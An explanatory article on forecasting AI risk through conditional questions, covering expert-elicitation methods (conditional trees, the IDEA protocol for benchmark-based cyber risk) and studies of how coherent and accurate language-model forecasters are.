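McCaslin and colleagues developed conditional trees to find such events. In an interview of about an hour, the interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000. She then brainstormed events that could happen by a date such as 2030 and would greatly raise her estimate. She picked the best one and said what her estimate would become if it happened. Supposing that this event had occurred, she did the same for a later date, and then usually for a third. The researchers offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions.

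They then cut the 75 questions to a shortlist of 13, mostly by having superforecasters and colleagues who knew the experts' views make quick estimates. Eight superforecasters who thought extinction unlikely spent about 20 minutes on each question, and 11 experts who were worried about it answered three or six each.

#### What one event is worth

The value of a question is the amount its answer would be expected to change someone's forecast. If a probability moves from p to r, the size of the change is

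r × ln(r/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

This is how much she would expect her logarithmic score, another proper score, to improve if she used r instead of p. The researchers calculate the improvement if the event happens and if it doesn't, then average the two, weighting each by its probability. They then divide by the value of learning for certain whether extinction will occur.

One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. The same forecaster thought there was a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be cutting many people off from their money, votes or freedom of movement. If that happened, the forecaster would raise the extinction forecast to 10%.

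- If the event happens, the change from 0.1% to 10% has a size of 0.367.
- If it doesn't, the forecast falls to about 0.05%, a change of 0.00015.
- The average is 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015, or about 0.0020.
- Knowing the answer about extinction would be worth 0.0079.

The question therefore scores 25% of the maximum. A question about an event this unlikely would usually score close to zero, but half of this person's extinction risk comes from scenarios in which the event happens.

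The group's average for the question was 3.6%, the highest of any question for 2030. Without this person it would have been about 0.5%. The others thought the event was much more likely, at 18% on average, but three of them would not have changed their extinction forecast and one would have lowered it.

#### Which events would change minds

The two groups valued different events. The table shows the average share of the maximum value for five of them.

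| Event | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI cuts many people off from money, votes or movement | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI that seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, spending on AI is high but safety looks poor | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, nobody has built AGI that reliably does what people intend | 0.4% | 14.7% |

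Superforecasters mostly wanted evidence of concrete harm, while the experts cared more about whether researchers could make AI safe. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports a similar split: theoretical arguments did not move the sceptics, but they were open to demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. The two findings are not independent, because the same eight superforecasters took part in both projects.

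The last event in the table would raise the experts' extinction forecast by about half on average, but lower the superforecasters' by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of safe AGI as a sign that there was no AGI at all. A designer who wanted to ask only about failed safety research would have to state in the question that AGI exists.

Even the most valuable event would reduce the average superforecaster's uncertainty by only about 6%. The rankings could easily change with a larger panel, because only four to six experts answered each question and none of the differences between questions was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

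For events by 2030, superforecasters found the interview questions nine times as informative on average as the most popular AI questions on forecasting sites. This probably overstates the advantage, because the same superforecasters had helped filter the interview questions and nobody had filtered the popular ones for value.

McCaslin and colleagues have since posted four of the events on Metaculus, each paired with the extinction question. Forecasters there estimate how likely extinction would be if the event happens and if it doesn't. The series closes in July 2100, but once the 2030 events resolve, researchers can check whether people update by as much as they predicted.

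### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

Two experts can read the same precise condition and imagine different things, and neither will find out if they work alone. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) gives them a chance to discover the difference. Experts research the question and each give a private first estimate. They then look at one another's answers and discuss why they differ. Finally, each gives a second private estimate, and the researchers combine these by formula, so the group doesn't have to agree.

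In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used the protocol in a pilot study on cyberattacks. The condition was how well an AI model did on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The comments on the online post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* include an example of such a question: how likely is a particular attacker to succeed at one step of an attack on a particular target, given access to a model that can solve Cybench tasks up to a stated difficulty?

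The question leaves open whether the defenders have the same model and whether the company that built it is watching for misuse, among other things. In a discussion, someone is likely to raise these gaps, and the researchers can settle them before the second estimate. The experts in the Delphi study exchanged written reasons but had no such discussion, and they took "pragmatic mitigations" to mean anything from content labels to controls on computing power.

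Murray and colleagues built the protocol into their later method for modelling AI risks. Each expert gives a most likely value and a confidence interval for the number of attackers, how often they try, each step's chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. A computer then draws random values from these ranges many times to produce a range for the total damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) applies the method to Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench. Once the researchers know how risk changes with the benchmark score, they can estimate the risk from a new model without consulting the experts again.

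A commenter on the post thought it would be more accurate to show cybersecurity experts the model, tell them everything it can do, and ask for the annual damage. This argument has some merit, because a benchmark score leaves out much of what is known about a model. But an estimate for one model is little help in estimating the damage from the next, and a conditional question shows which step of the attack the experts think AI makes easier. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches against losses that later occurred. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 22 specialists, list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the obstacles to modelling AI risk.

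### AI systems as forecasters

Murray and colleagues also explore using AI models as estimators, because few people are expert in both AI and a field such as cyberattacks. Models are convenient for testing conditional questions too, since a researcher can ask a model each version of a question thousands of times, each time in a new chat where it has no access to its earlier answers.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models against ten rules, three of which involve conditions, including the law of total probability and the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities. They counted a set of answers as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the multiplication rule on 41% of sets built from prediction-market questions and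 66% of those built from news stories. It failed the law of total probability on 47% and 45%, respectively.

Models that followed the multiplication rule more closely also forecast more accurately, with correlations of 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the law of total probability, the correlations were 0.20 and −0.11. One possible reason is that a forecaster can satisfy the law of total probability by answering 50% to everything, since half of 50% plus half of 50% is 50%. The same answers break the multiplication rule, which requires a 25% chance that both events happen. Survey designers could therefore add a question about the joint event as a further check, although people are poor at estimating the probability of combined events.

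Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a model's answers to make them consistent, but this didn't reliably make them more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by training a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts before reconciling them. Their method reduced the Brier score by 9.3% and inconsistency by 82–90%. Without the reasoning, accuracy improved by only 2.7%. They did not test conditional questions, but their result is a good argument for collecting written reasons in any survey whose answers may need to be reconciled.

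#### Are current models coherent?

The best recent models are much more coherent than o1-mini was, at least on puzzles. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records, such as conflicting reports on a claim along with each source's past accuracy. In separate chats, each model estimated the chance that the claim was true, the chance that a source was careful, the chance that the claim was true if the source was careful, and the chance that it was true if the source was careless. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the first estimate differed from the one calculated from the other three by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

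In every model, a larger gap went with a larger error, so the sum test can flag an unreliable answer before anyone knows the truth, but it can't show which answer to replace. When Gemini's answers conflicted, the weighted sum was usually closer to the truth, but for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer had the smaller average error.

The wording around a question also affects the answer. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about future stock returns and calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against their answers. This profit ranged from about 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked. Adding questions that linked two stocks or several days made the answers less coherent, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the guaranteed profit tenfold. Researchers can calculate this measure without knowing the outcomes, so they could apply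 it to forecasts for 2100.

Coherent conditional answers can still be wrong, and Lee and colleagues found a way to measure the error. They paused eight computer-run games of FreeCiv, a strategy game about rival civilisations, and replayed each one 1,000 times from that point to estimate the true conditional probabilities. They asked 24 models for a forecast, revealed one fact about the game's future, and asked again.

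When the fact should have moved the forecast by more than five points, the models moved it in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they often moved it by the wrong amount, and on average the second forecasts were no more accurate than the first. No model beat a simple rule that ignored the fact and used averages from other games.

The models did better with an imposed condition. Lee and colleagues simulated an epidemic among 5,000 people, told the models that a quarter, half or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21, and asked how many people would then be infected. All 23 models beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. This doesn't show that imposed conditions are easier in general, because epidemics, unlike rival civilisations, follow well-known equations. Lee and colleagues also ran the models at their lowest available reasoning settings, so the models might update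 by a more accurate amount with more reasoning.
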